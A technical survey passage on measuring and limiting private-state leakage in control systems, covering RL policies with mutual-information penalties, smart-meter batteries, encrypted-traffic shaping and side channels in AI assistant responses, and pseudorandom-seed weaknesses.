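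## Simulations with learned policies

Exact methods exist for linear systems and small state spaces, but they become impractical for larger or less regular systems. Designers can instead train a policy in simulation by reinforcement learning and penalise it for actions that reveal the private state. Cundy and Ermon worked out how to do this, mainly for an eavesdropper who sees a single action.

### Putting a price on leakage

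Their policy sees the private state X_t and the other variables S_t and chooses an action U_t. The aim is to earn the highest expected total reward while keeping I(U_t; X_t) below a limit at every step. Cundy and Ermon replace each limit with a price λ_t, so that the policy maximises

E[total reward] − Σ λ_t · I(U_t; X_t), summed over t from 1 to T

In principle, the trainer adjusts each price until the leakage meets its limit. In the experiments, they simply tried a few prices by hand.

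A simulated run shows its reward directly, but it doesn't show its leakage. An action reveals occupancy only if the policy would have acted differently in the other state, so the leakage depends on how the policy behaves across many runs. Cundy and Ermon therefore train a second neural network, the discriminator, to play the eavesdropper. It receives an action and returns a probability for each private state. Training repeats four steps:

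1. The current policy controls the simulated system for a batch of runs.
2. The trainer adjusts the discriminator to give higher probabilities to the private states that actually occurred.
3. For each action, the trainer calculates r_t = log₂[p(X_t | U_t)/p(X_t)], which compares the probability of the true private state with and without knowledge of the action. The average of r_t estimates the leakage.
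4. The trainer makes actions that lead to high rewards more likely and actions that lead to high values of r_t less likely.

When occupied and empty are equally likely and the heater matches occupancy 75% of the time, r_t is log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.585 bits for a match and log₂(0.25/0.5) = −1 bit for a mismatch. The average, 0.75 × 0.585 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.189 bits, is the mutual information.

The fourth step has to adjust earlier actions too, because they determine the situations in which the policy acts later. Let π be the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and let ∇ be the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. Then

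∇I(U_t; X_t) = E[r_t · Σ ∇ log π(U_k | S_k, X_k)], summed over k from 1 to t

The term with k = t changes the action the eavesdropper sees. The terms with smaller k change the chance of reaching a state in which a good action reveals X_t. Without them, training would ignore the later leakage that an early precaution prevents. The discriminator's probabilities also change with the policy, but if the discriminator is exact, these changes average to zero, so the trainer can hold it fixed during this step.

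Cundy and Ermon use a model of the system to calculate the earlier terms. They weight each action the policy might have taken by how much more likely the next state is after that action than under the policy's average behaviour. They leave open whether an estimate is possible without a model, but the formula above provides one, since the runs supply every term. A model should still make the estimate less noisy.

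They also offer a penalty on I(U_1:T, S_1:T; X_1:T), which covers an eavesdropper who sees every action and every non-private variable. This penalty needs no model either, but it can be useless as a guide to what single actions reveal. Suppose a bank customer's minority status affects their starting income and nothing afterwards. Someone who sees the starting income then already has all the information about status that the record can contain. Every policy that ignores status therefore has the same trajectory leakage, and so the same penalty, however much its actions reveal about status.

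### Buying a VPN before browsing

In the simplest experiment, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites in each of 10 steps. The owner has one of four internet addresses, which is the private state. Each address has one matching mirror (a copy of the site) that connects quickly and earns a reward of 1, while the other three mirrors earn 0.5. The assistant can also use a step to buy a VPN, which earns nothing in that step but makes every mirror earn 0.9 afterwards.

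| Policy | Total reward | Leakage per action (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the matching mirror | 10 | 2 |
| Always use the same mirror, no VPN | 6.25 | 0 |
| Buy the VPN, then always use the same mirror | 8.1 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the trained policy used the matching mirror and leaked 1.38 nats per action (1.99 bits), almost the whole address. With a penalty, it learned to buy the VPN first and then use one mirror for every address, which reduced the measured leakage to 0.0047 nats (0.007 bits). By Fano's inequality, an eavesdropper who sees one action can then guess the address correctly at most about 29% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing blindly.

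Privacy reduced the reward by 19% here. If the policy had only been able to ignore the address, the reduction would have been 37.5%. Buying the VPN earns more than ignoring the address only in sessions of at least four steps. With three steps, buying it earns 1.8 and ignoring the address earns 1.875.

In this task, Cundy and Ermon calculated the leakage using the frequencies of addresses and actions in each batch, without a discriminator. The trainer also had access to the true dynamics. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty leads the policy to plan ahead, but it doesn't test whether a learned discriminator can measure leakage.

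They also ran a differentially private version of Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of each action in each state. At the highest noise level, it still leaked 0.11 nats (0.16 bits) and had a reward of 7.5, while their own policy leaked 0.004 nats and had a reward of 8.10. With a leakage of 0.11 nats, the eavesdropper can guess correctly at most 47% of the time.

The comparison is imperfect because the private Q-learner is designed to hide the reward function. It guarantees that changing any reward by less than 1 barely changes the distribution of learned values. This is closer to protecting training records, as in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025), than to hiding the present state from someone who sees the actions. Any drop in leakage about the address is a side effect of noisier decisions. The available code also accepted only a single continuous state variable,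 so Cundy and Ermon had to represent the eight states as slices of the interval from 0 to 1.

A fairer comparison would be with a policy whose actions are differentially private with respect to the address. The policy that buys the VPN and then always uses the same mirror is differentially private with ε = 0, because it acts identically for all four addresses. The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer mutual information to differential privacy as a measure.

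The figure of 0.11 nats may also be partly sampling error, because frequencies in a small batch make independent variables look related. With this task's batch size of 32 runs, a policy that picked one of the four mirrors at random would show about 0.14 nats, although its true leakage is zero.

Many tasks have no equivalent of the VPN. In another simulation, the policy decides each year whether to give a household food assistance, and the private state is race. The starting incomes come from census records of 5,304 households in Washington, D.C. Without a penalty, the policy helps exactly those below the poverty level of $24,900, and since income correlates with race, its decisions reveal something about race. With the penalty, the measured leakage disappears because the policy gives assistance partly at random. Incomes then no longer cluster at the poverty level, so assistance follows need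 less closely.

### When the discriminator misses the leak

In the particle task, a particle moves in two dimensions under random forces, and at each step the policy pushes it up, down, left or right to keep it near the centre. One of the two coordinates is private. A learned discriminator network takes the action as input and outputs a normal distribution for the private coordinate. Training drives the leakage measured by this discriminator to zero, but the particle drifts much further in the private direction, which lowers the reward. Cundy and Ermon then measured the leakage again with a kernel density estimate, which doesn't assume a particular distribution shape. This second estimate rises in the later steps, as the particle's position becomes less normally distributed.

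Fitting normal distributions can miss a leak completely. Suppose the policy pushes left or right with equal probability. When it pushes left, the particle is at −1 or +1 with equal probability. When it pushes right, the particle is at 0 half the time and at −√2 or +√2 a quarter of the time each. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both cases, so a discriminator that fits normal distributions measures zero leakage. But the two pushes never occur at the same position, so the action reveals one full bit about the particle's position.

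In general, the estimate equals

I(X; U) − D₁ + D₂

where D₁ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the discriminator's posterior from the true one, and D₂ is the divergence of the fitted prior from the true prior. Neither can be negative. If the designer knows the prior exactly, D₂ is zero and the estimate is a lower bound on the leakage. A weak discriminator has a large D₁ and understates the leak. If the prior is fitted too, as in the particle task, the estimate can err in either direction.

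Training makes the problem worse, because the policy gains as much from increasing the discriminator's error as from reducing the real leakage.

The discriminator seems to have underestimated leakage in another simulation, where a delivery service moves its base towards a client whose position drifts at random. The private state is which of two groups the client belongs to. One group starts around position 0 and the other around position 2, both with variance 0.5. The reported leakage is about 0.45 nats without the penalty on whole trajectories and 0.35 with it. But the measure includes the client's positions, which the service cannot influence. The starting position alone reveals 0.50 nats about the group, so no policy can leak less than that, and both reported figures are too low. The apparent improvement may come partly or entirely from a change in the discriminator's error.

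The same simulation shows that limiting leakage from one action can fail to prevent leakage from later ones. When Cundy and Ermon heavily penalized leakage at the first step only, the policy treated both groups identically at that step, even though this moved the base away from one of them. At the next step, it revealed a large amount about the group.

The trained discriminator in the particle task has two layers of 256 units, so its failure to infer the private state is little evidence that an eavesdropper with unlimited computation would also fail. The 2024 version of the paper, which Cundy and Ermon wrote with Rishi Desai, adds a more powerful estimator for systems with differentiable dynamics and tests on high-dimensional tasks, but with any learned estimate, it is still unclear how much a low value proves.

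Researchers have carried the approach over to chains of language-model agents. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) penalises the mutual information between each agent's output and its sensitive variable. It estimates this quantity with Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE), a method that trains a network f to score pairs of variables. For any such f,

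I(X; U) ≥ E[f(X, U)] − ln E[e^f(X′, U′)] nats

where X′ and U′ are drawn independently, so that they carry no information about each other. The agents are therefore trained to minimise a lower bound, and the bound can fall while the leakage doesn't. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) describes near-zero readings from such networks as non-detections by one particular family of networks. It adds that a second lower-bound estimator doesn't help, since two lower bounds still give no upper limit.

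Estimators designed as upper bounds also depend on the quality of a network. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) describes one, vCLUB, that replaces the true conditional distribution with a learned one. The result is an upper bound only if the learned distribution fits well enough. *Feedback Lunch* (2025) tested an estimator of this type on secret messages with 3 bits of entropy, and the leakage estimates often exceeded 3 bits.

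### What samples can and cannot prove

More data only partly solves the problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that calculates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, the result is at most

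2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%, however large the true mutual information is.

Suppose a heater's settings over a week reveal exactly which hours someone was home. If the 168 hours are independent and equally likely to be occupied or empty, the settings leak 168 bits. But from 1,000 simulated weeks, no procedure that makes no assumptions about the data's distribution can reliably certify a leak of more than 18.8 nats, or 27 bits.

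A sample can't show how many possibilities it came from. If 1,000 weekly histories are drawn from 2^168 equally likely ones, they will all be different. But if the household had only 100 million equally likely histories, the 1,000 drawn would still all be different 99.5% of the time. Such a household can reveal at most 26.6 bits, so a procedure that must be right for every household can't report more than that.

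McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original paper on MINE, which claimed that a moderate number of samples guarantees an accurate estimate. The proof applied an inequality for bounded variables to e^f, which can have an enormous range even though f is bounded. Rare samples can dominate the average of e^f, and a finite batch will probably not contain them.

Their theorem limits how large a leak an auditor can prove. A designer needs proof that the leak is small, and samples alone can't provide this either when the private state has many possible values. Suppose the heater's setting on Monday morning is a fixed but haphazard yes-or-no function of the whole previous week. No week repeats in the sample, so the settings look like 1,000 independent coin tosses. But the eavesdropper, who is assumed to know the function, learns a full bit about the week from each setting.

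The obstacle is much smaller when there are few states and actions. With two occupancy states and two heater settings, a designer can run the policy many times and count how often each combination occurs. For larger problems, McAllester and Stratos recommend fitting the two entropies in H(X) − H(X | U) separately. This works well in their tests, but the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. The estimate in the particle task has this form.

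### Known noise and exact posteriors

A designer can still guarantee a limit on the leak by adding randomness with a known distribution after the learned part of the policy. Suppose that any network chooses the heater's setting, and an independent fair coin toss replaces its choice half the time. The setting then matches the network's choice with probability 0.75. By the data-processing inequality, one setting reveals at most 0.189 bits about occupancy or any other information available to the network. With fresh coin tosses each hour, 24 settings reveal at most about 4.5 bits about any secret that the heater doesn't affect. If a network's motor command always lies between −1 and 1, adding normal noise with standard deviation 1 limits the leak to half a bit per step. These limits don't depend on a discriminator or on the training, but the noise also makes control worse in situations where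 the network's choice would have revealed nothing.

The leakage is also easier to calculate if the designer can compute the true posterior. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which concerns text generation, does this for a secret S that is equally likely to have any of m values. After each session H, the exact posterior has some remaining entropy, and

I(S; H) = log m − E[remaining entropy]

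The designer averages the remaining entropy over simulated sessions. This estimate has sampling error but no error from a badly trained eavesdropper. An attack gives only a lower bound on the leakage.

*On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) studies linear systems with quadratic costs, normally distributed commands and a penalty on mutual information. It proves that an optimal solution exists and gives conditions under which the best policy responds to the state with some randomness, and conditions under which it follows a fixed sequence of commands. A fixed sequence reveals nothing about the state, so when it is optimal, the penalty outweighs the benefit of feedback.

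### Hiding a secret from sensors

Shi and colleagues train policies by gradient methods, using the exact posterior instead of a discriminator. Their observer knows the policy and the model. It sees readings from sensors in the environment, but not the actions. The policy maximises the observer's remaining uncertainty about a secret, such as whether the final state is in a secret set, subject to a minimum total reward.

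For a known system with finitely many states, each possible reading o has a matrix whose entries give the probability of producing o in state j and then moving to state i. Multiplying the matrices for a sequence of readings gives the probability of the whole sequence, and from that the exact posterior of the secret. Because the policy's probabilities enter each matrix in a simple way, the derivative follows from the product rule and includes the effect of every earlier action. Molloy and Nair's planning method doesn't apply here because the observer can't see the actions, so the uncertainty doesn't split into a sum over steps.

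Exact calculation over all sequences soon requires too much computation as the number of steps grows. In the main example, each step has six possible readings, so there are about 2.2 billion possible sequences over 12 steps. The trainer therefore samples sequences and computes the posterior exactly for each one.

In that example, a robot moves on a grid with five sensor zones. A sensor detects the robot with probability 0.7 and otherwise reports nothing. The robot earns rewards at goal cells and must collect at least 0.3 on average.

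| Secret | Uncertainty left (bits) | Maximum (bits) | Reward reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot ends in a secret cell | 0.888 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Which of three cells it started in | 1.01 | 1.58 | 0.311 |

Fano's inequality implies that the observer guesses the final cell wrong at least 30% of the time. The starting cell is harder to hide because the robot has to pass through sensor zones on its way to a goal. For that cell, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 23%, while a blind guess would be wrong 67% of the time.

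A third example uses a graph with seven states, and the secret is the agent's progress on a task. The trained policy leaves the observer with 1.115 of a possible 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the secret, and the observer's best guess is wrong 38.4% of the time. Shi and colleagues also trained baseline policies with a bonus for random actions, at 11 strengths. The observer's error rate against these reached only about 20%. The baselines randomise regardless of what the sensors can detect, whereas the first policy sends the agent through sensor zones when this makes the agent's history more ambiguous.

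Memory can also help a policy hide a secret. In a two-step example, an agent can wait at the start or move, which takes it to the secret state or another state with equal probability. Each of those two states has a sensor that detects the agent half the time at every step. A policy with memory can wait exactly once and then move, so the sensor has only one chance to detect the agent, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. A policy without memory must wait with the same probability at each step, and the best one leaves about 0.41 bits.

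These figures hold, apart from sampling error, against an observer with unlimited computation because the posterior is exact. They depend on the model being correct. The method is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, but not necessarily the global one.

### A quantizer and a controller for a building

*Optimal Privacy-Aware Co-Design of Quantizer and Controller in Networked Control Systems* (Weng and Nekouei, April 2026) returns to learned estimates. Its design controls the carbon dioxide level in a building while trying to hide how many people are inside. A quantizer turns each measurement into one of four symbols and sends it to a remote controller, which sets the ventilation. The eavesdropper sees the symbols and the commands. The design minimises the control cost plus λ times the mutual information between the whole occupancy history and everything the eavesdropper sees.

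They prove that the controller needs no randomness. The eavesdropper already sees the symbols from which the controller computes its command, so a random command would hide nothing. Only the quantizer hides information, by randomising its output based on the eavesdropper's current belief, like the estimator that Weng and colleagues designed for the same kind of building.

Exact optimisation is intractable because the leakage at each step depends on every possible past measurement. Weng and Nekouei train a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, as both quantizer and controller, and estimate the leakage with two classifiers. Each classifier learns to distinguish the real symbol from one drawn uniformly at random. Both receive the earlier symbols and commands, and the first also receives the occupancy history. The difference between their log odds estimates the leakage, which is how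 much the occupancy history helps to predict the symbol.

In the simulation, occupancy is 0, 1 or 2 and changes slowly over 50 steps. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 increases the average control cost by 17.6%, from 1.098 to 1.291, and lowers the accuracy of an occupancy estimator from 82.1% to 63.4%. The transition probabilities imply that occupancy equals 1 half of the time in the long run, so always guessing 1 is about 50% accurate. The estimator's advantage over that guess therefore drops from 32 percentage points to 13. As λ rises, the quantizer sends the same symbol more often, which hides changes in occupancy but also gives the controller poorer information about the air.

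The remaining 13 points are one estimator's score, and the best possible eavesdropper does at least as well, so they aren't an upper limit. The leakage estimate isn't an upper or lower bound either, because the classifiers' errors enter it with opposite signs. One way to get an upper limit would be to make the quantizer replace its chosen symbol with a uniformly random one at a fixed rate. At a rate of one half, each symbol would reveal at most 0.45 bits, whatever the networks had learned.

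## Tests on real electricity and network signals

In a simulation, the designer sets the probability of every private state and can calculate the leak from those probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a household's electricity use or a person's internet traffic, so researchers who work with real signals mostly train attackers on recordings and measure how often the attackers guess correctly, with and without a defence.

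### A battery that reshapes the load

A smart meter reports a household's electricity use to the utility almost as it happens. Appliances draw power in recognisable patterns, so the readings can show when people cook, sleep or go away. As with the heater, encryption can't hide the physical signal, but a rechargeable battery can change it by letting the house draw power at one time and use it at another.

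Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, treat the battery's charging rule as a controller. In each period the house needs X_t units of energy and the policy draws Y_t units from the grid. The battery's charge S_t makes up the difference:

S_t+1 = S_t + Y_t − X_t

The policy must always meet the demand, and the charge can't fall below zero or exceed the battery's capacity. The eavesdropper sees every Y_t. The policy minimises the leakage rate, which is the mutual information between the whole demand history (with the starting charge) and the readings, divided by the number of periods:

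(1/T) · I(X_1:T, S_1; Y_1:T)

In the simplest model, a fair coin flip each period determines whether the house needs one unit or none, and the battery holds one unit. Without the battery, the leak is 1 bit per period. Drawing a unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full does not reduce the leak, because each reading then equals the previous period's demand.

A better rule tosses a fair coin to decide whether to draw a unit when the battery is empty and the house needs nothing, or when the battery is full and the house needs a unit. In the other two cases the rule has no choice, and the reading equals the true demand. The resulting readings look like fair coin tosses. David Varodayan and Ashish Khisti found numerically that this rule leaks 0.5 bits per period, and Li and colleagues later proved that no other rule leaks less.

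By Fano's inequality, a leak of 0.5 bits means that no eavesdropper can guess the demand correctly in more than 89% of periods. Under the exact posterior, the best guess is always that the demand equalled the reading, even given later readings, and this guess is right only 75% of the time.

Li and colleagues show that when demand is independent from one period to the next, the lowest possible leakage rate is the minimum of I(S − X; X) over all distributions of the battery charge S, with S independent of the demand X. For the fair coin and a battery that holds m units, this minimum is −log₂ cos(π/(m + 3)) bits.

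| Battery capacity (units) | Least leak per period (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.014 |

Once the battery is large, doubling its size cuts the leak to about a quarter. Li and colleagues also calculate the leak for a house with six identical appliances, each on half the time. The house's demand has an entropy of 2.33 bits per period, and the best policy leaks 0.46 bits with a five-unit battery and 0.38 bits with a six-unit one.

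The modeled battery is ideal, but a real one loses energy and wears out. Under the one-unit rule, the battery goes through a full cycle every eight periods on average, or three cycles a day with hourly readings. If it loses a tenth of the energy put into it, the household uses 2.5% more electricity.

A battery also can't hide long absences. Over any period, the difference between the energy drawn from the grid and the energy used is at most the battery's capacity. Suppose a household uses 10 kWh a day when people are home and 3 kWh when they are away. A two-week holiday lowers the total by 98 kWh, and a 10 kWh battery can hide only about a tenth of that. The coin model doesn't include long absences, so its leakage rates don't reflect this. Li and colleagues extend their method to demand that depends on the previous period, using dynamic programming over the eavesdropper's beliefs about demand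 and battery charge, but the method still requires the demand probabilities as input.

The cheapest time to charge a battery may not be the most private. In *Privacy-cost trade-off in a smart meter system with a renewable energy source*, Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2019) minimise a weighted sum of leakage and energy cost for a house whose renewable source fills the battery at random moments. They assume that the utility also knows those moments. In their calculations, a much simpler policy came close to the optimal one.

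### Attackers trained on household recordings

A designer who doesn't trust a demand model can train a policy instead. *Proactive Load-Shaping Strategies with Privacy-Cost Trade-offs in Residential Households* (2024) does so with deep reinforcement learning, again weighing privacy against cost. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) uses two sets of recordings from real homes, UK-DALE and REDD. Its attackers use load monitoring, which infers from the total load which appliances are running.

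Zhang and Mustafa's policy makes the battery imitate appliances that aren't running. During training, the policy gets a higher reward when a separate network does a poor job of reconstructing the load. The policy therefore doesn't depend on any one attacker, and they report that the protection carried over well to different attack models and appliances. These results are better evidence than a test against the attacker used in training, but they cover only the attackers tested. An eavesdropper who knows the policy could learn to recognise and discount its imitations.

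Another approach leaves the load unchanged and distorts the reported data. *Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Data Release for Smart Meters* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2019) trains one neural network to distort the readings and another to infer from them whether anyone is home. It uses directed information as the privacy measure and tests attackers with limited or full access to the training data. The distortion makes the readings less useful to the utility. The true load still flows through the cable, so the method protects only against someone who relies on the reports.

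### Shaping network traffic

A device that sends encrypted messages has much the same problem as the house. Encryption hides the contents, but an eavesdropper can still see the sizes and timing of the packets, which depend on what the person is doing. *Information-Theoretic Security in Stochastic Control Systems* (Venkitasubramaniam, Yao and Pradhan, 2015) uses one control framework for both smart-grid demand and the timing of anonymous traffic. A queue can hold back bytes as a battery holds back energy. Unlike the house, the sender can also hide the total by adding dummy bytes that the receiver throws away, though this uses more bandwidth.

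Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that efficient traffic must leak something. Take two equally likely activities and a statistic of the traffic with values between −1 and 1. Let g be the gap between its averages for the two activities, s the most that encryption and shaping may shift either average, and r the share of the remaining gap that survives on its way to the observer. If g is greater than 2s, the leak is at least

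[r(g − 2s)/2]² / (2 ln 2) bits

With g = 0.5, s = 0.1 and r = 1, this is 0.016 bits. The result depends on the limit s, which represents how much bandwidth or time the designer is willing to use. Sending packets of constant size at a constant rate, whatever the activity, exceeds any such limit but leaks nothing through packet size or timing.

NetShaper, by Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, lies between those extremes and has a differential privacy guarantee. Two boxes stand at the edges of two private networks and shape everything that passes between them:

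1. The sending box puts outgoing bytes in a queue.
2. At fixed intervals, it measures the length of the queue, adds normally distributed noise and sends that many bytes. It fills any shortfall with dummy bytes, which look the same once encrypted.
3. It drops any byte that has waited longer than a set window.
4. The receiving box discards the dummies and passes on the rest.

Two streams are adjacent if the bytes they send differ by at most a set amount in any window. Dropping old bytes prevents differences from earlier windows from accumulating in the queue, so this amount is also the sensitivity. Splitting the noisy total into packets is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

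For video, Sabzi and colleagues chose a window of 5 seconds, one measurement per second and a sensitivity of 2.5 megabytes, which covers 99% of the differences in their collection. To reach ε = 1 over four measurements, with δ of one in a million, they need about 18 megabytes of noise per measurement, while the median video needs only about 0.1 megabytes per second. The box reduces this overhead by capping each transfer at 1.7 megabytes per viewer, but a lone viewer would still send roughly eight times the necessary data. The noise doesn't grow with the number of viewers, so the overhead per viewer is much lower when many share a tunnel.

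At ε = 1, every 5-second video segment still arrived in time to play. For small web objects, the average response took 30 milliseconds with measurements every 10 milliseconds, and 77 milliseconds with measurements every 100 milliseconds. Sending traffic at a constant rate, set for the busiest load of 1,000 clients, needed about a thousand times as much extra bandwidth as NetShaper.

The guarantee weakens as a stream goes on. Sabzi and colleagues calculate a total ε of 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. With noise of this size, the best test for telling apart two streams that differ by the full 2.5 megabytes at every measurement would be right 80% to 90% of the time after five minutes and more than 99% after an hour. The guarantee also assumes that the box finishes preparing its data on schedule, because a delay that depends on the traffic would itself leak information.

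Sabzi and colleagues tested attackers at far weaker privacy settings. They streamed each of 40 videos 100 times and trained a neural network classifier to identify the video from its traffic. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time on unshaped traffic and 2.5% of the time on traffic shaped to a constant rate, which is the same as guessing. NetShaper defeated the classifier for values of ε up to 1,000.

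They acknowledge that even ε = 200 is too large to guarantee anything in theory. At that setting the noise is below 0.3 megabytes, while the queues of a typical pair of videos differ by 1.63 megabytes. An eavesdropper who had recordings of all 40 videos and compared each one with the full five minutes of traffic would probably identify the right one, so the result is better evidence of the classifier's limits than of the noise's protection.

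Other defences add less overhead but offer no such guarantee. Liu and colleagues cite one website defence that adds about 31% to bandwidth and 34% to delay, and a 2025 defence that reduces an attacker's accuracy to 48.3% while using 18% more bandwidth.

### Topics of encrypted conversations with AI assistants

Most AI assistants send their answers a few characters at a time, as the language model produces them. The usual encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each piece, so an observer can work out the length of each piece, and can also time the pauses between them.

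In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the sizes and timing of a language model's encrypted answers reveal the topic of a question. They asked 28 commercial models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on these measurements and tested them on phrasings held out of training.

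Each classifier's score is the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and blind guessing would score about 46% in this test. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The topic was harder to detect with Amazon's and Google's models, where scores ranged from 71% to 84%.

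McDonald and Bar Or also project that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were about it. This is much weaker evidence than the scores, because the published figures fit a test with no false alarms among only about 2,340 unrelated questions per model. A single false alarm would cut the projected precision at 20% recall from 100% to 4.5%. The test shows that the topic leaks, but it's too small to show that someone could pick out rare conversations from a whole country's traffic.

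They tried three defences on GPT-4o mini, a model that remained easy to attack.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens (word fragments) at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding helps so little partly because it doesn't change the timing. It also averages out over a long answer, since the random variation in total length grows with the square root of the number of pieces, while a consistent difference between two topics grows in proportion to that number. Fake packets don't slow the answer, but they double or triple the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models than for GPT-4o mini, and McDonald and Bar Or could not explain the exception.

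OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after the measurements. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. They also call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because the classifiers were still improving with more training data.

An application built on a provider's model may not inherit the provider's defences. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of deploying such applications and found full defences in only one. Their classifiers identified the topics of medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy, and another method recovered around 70% of the information in each conversation on average.

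Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. They sorted the prompts into six kinds, such as summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. A classifier given only the size and timing of the answers identified the kind of prompt correctly 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for random guessing. The collection has only 60 different prompts, ten of each kind, so accuracy on the wider variety of prompts that people really send could be quite different.

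Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded the network traffic of teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. They could identify the kind of task from the traffic between the agents and their models about 85% of the time. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% when the agents talked directly to each other and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. They didn't test padding, and they recommend shaping the whole traffic pattern because hiding packet sizes alone leaves the other signals visible.

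### Attacker accuracy as evidence

A successful attack shows that some information leaked, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the amount from the attacker's error rate. For the six kinds of prompt, an error rate of 32.6% means that at least 0.92 of a possible 2.58 bits leaked. For a classifier that names one of 100 videos with 99% accuracy, the lower bound is 6.5 of 6.64 bits. Apart from sampling error, these bounds hold whatever the true distribution of the traffic within each class. A better defence of the same data cannot lower them.

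Pouryousef and colleagues also estimate leakage directly, and report that packet burst sizes reveal 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify which of the ten models is answering. Their estimate assumes that the selected features are independent given the model. Like the learned estimates in simulations, it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true leakage.

A trained attacker's accuracy doesn't set an upper limit on what an eavesdropper could infer. In the same benchmark, the prompt classifier was right 67.4% of the time with 22 features of the answers, but only 65.1% with all 168 features of the traffic in both directions. An eavesdropper with the exact posterior can't do worse by seeing more, so the second classifier must have missed information in its features.

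Attackers also become less accurate when conditions differ from their training data. One classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on agents in one arrangement and tested on the other, though an eavesdropper could record and train on both arrangements. Rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%, but that classifier had learned from the original wording.

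The clearest warning against relying on one classifier comes from the video recordings of Sabzi and colleagues. They first trained an established classifier on unshaped traffic. It was right 85% of the time with 20 videos and 61% with 40, but with 100 it was right 1% of the time, the same as a blind guess. That test alone could have suggested that a large enough library hides what people watch. They then built a new classifier, which was right more than 99% of the time on the same recordings.

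## Failures found in implementations

A privacy proof describes an ideal mechanism that draws truly random numbers, calculates exactly and reveals only its listed outputs to the eavesdropper. A real thermostat generates its random numbers from a short seed, rounds every result and takes a measurable amount of time for each calculation. Researchers have built attacks that exploit each of these differences, and some recover private data exactly from systems whose proofs were correct.

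### Noise from a short seed

Most software gets its noise from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that turns a short random number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the seed can recompute the whole sequence.

Suppose the heater matches occupancy with probability 0.75 each hour, and a generator with a 128-bit seed decides when it matches and when it does the opposite. An unbounded eavesdropper who has recorded the heater's settings can undo the noise:

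1. They run the generator, whose design is public, from each of the 2^128 possible seeds. Each seed gives a list of hours in which the heater would have done the opposite.
2. For each seed, they reverse the recorded settings in those hours. The result is one candidate history of occupancy per seed.
3. They compare how likely the candidates are, given the household's habits.

The record and the seed together determine the true history, so the eavesdropper can't be more uncertain about the history than about the seed. With Z for the seed,

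H(X_1:T | U_1:T) ≤ H(Z | U_1:T) ≤ 128 bits

This limit stays the same regardless of the record's length. If each hour is independent and equally likely to be occupied or empty, a year's history has 8,760 bits, and the heater leaks at least 8,632 of them. With truly random tosses, it would leak 1,653 bits.

When the household has regular habits, the eavesdropper can find the seed. Suppose occupancy changes from one hour to the next only 10% of the time. The right seed gives an occupancy history with long unbroken stretches, while a wrong one gives a history that changes about every other hour. About eleven days of records should be enough to rule out every wrong seed, by the method Shannon used to count the keys of a cipher that remain possible. From then on, the eavesdropper can tell from the heater's setting whether someone is home.

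Nobody can carry out this search today, since it would take about eleven trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second. The noise therefore still protects the household against real eavesdroppers, as long as no shortcut exists, but the guarantee now depends on their limited computing power. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel and Leclerc, 2020) states that differential privacy with δ = 0 is inconsistent with any pseudorandom generator. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) notes that the protection may also be temporary, because an adversary can store today's outputs and work out the seed later.

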